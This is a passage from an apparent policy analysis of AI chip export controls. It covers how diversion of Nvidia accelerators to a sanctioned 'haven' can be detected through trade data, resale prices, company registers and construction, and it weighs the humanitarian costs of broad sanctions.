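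Malaysia was also building data centers, so the jump doesn't prove diversion. Goods passing through major ports can also inflate a country's import figures. Comparing imports with installed equipment is a better test. Epoch cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unexplained, though some may have been in storage or in transit.

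Resale prices give a different kind of evidence about whether the refusal is still limiting supply. Smuggled accelerators have sold in China for up to 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, according to Epoch. A price that stays high suggests that supply is still limited, while a fall toward the maker's price suggests that goods are getting through or that buyers no longer want them. No government publishes black-market prices, but public tenders can reveal some. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, so individual prices can be hard to isolate. A haven could also stop publishing its tenders.

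Orders from new companies would appear in import records and license applications. Officials can compare these with company registers, which show when a firm was founded and sometimes who owns it. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, reportedly became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's chain of owners was hard to trace and might lead to China. Paperwork can also be false. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the October 2026 arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server company. According to the indictment, more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false end-user documents.

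Construction is the hardest sign to hide at a large site. Government satellites can show cooling equipment and substations, and the makers' order books can show whether transformers are still on the way. The haven's electricity records would help if its utility shared them. If the 440-megawatt site keeps growing months after the refusal, the haven has either a stockpile or another supplier. Satellite images would reveal little about the third haven's building.

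These signs can come late or not at all. In a case that Los Angeles prosecutors brought in August 2025, the alleged exports had begun in October 2022. In Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments of diverted processors worth $13.4 million, about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case alone. Epoch's middle estimate is that investigators detect about a quarter of diversion. Trade statistics that show little diversion are therefore weak evidence that a refusal is working.

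### Rival suppliers and harm to the public

Critics of sanctions say that broad measures drive a country toward rival suppliers and hurt its people more than its rulers. The evidence for harm is fairly strong. Afesorgbor found that sanctions reduced trade in essential products as well as other goods. *Winning the War*, a dissertation covering 160 countries from 1972 to 2005, found that sanctions were associated with fewer civil liberties, especially where the target had imported more from the sanctioning countries. The relationship may not be entirely causal, since governments that are becoming more repressive also attract sanctions.

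Electricity measures can be especially indiscriminate. The West African bloc ECOWAS imposed sanctions on Niger that required Nigeria to cut off Niger's power supply. The legal scholar Obiora Chinedu Okafor questions the legitimacy of those measures on the grounds that they were too broad, according to Afronomicslaw's summary of his essay. The same objection applies to the extra loss to Iran that Chowdhry and colleagues attribute to Chinese participation, which would have fallen largely on ordinary people. For a coalition that only wants to keep accelerators out of a haven, that loss is a drawback of the policy, not a measure of its success.

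Narrow end-use rules help with part of this problem because they let the haven's hospitals, factories and public grid keep buying from their usual suppliers. A rival supplier then gains the data center order but not the rest of the country's trade. The rules can't stop the haven from looking for that rival, as both larger cases show. For equipment such as transformers, they work only if the haven admits inspectors.

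Even a narrow rule can have broad effects if companies don't know where it ends. Most of the loss Egorov and colleagues measured was in goods that no government had banned from the country in question. A shipping company or bank might likewise drop every customer in the haven to be safe. Members could reduce that risk by publishing a list of permitted goods and buyers with the first warning and confirming in writing that sellers of medical and grid equipment will not face penalties.
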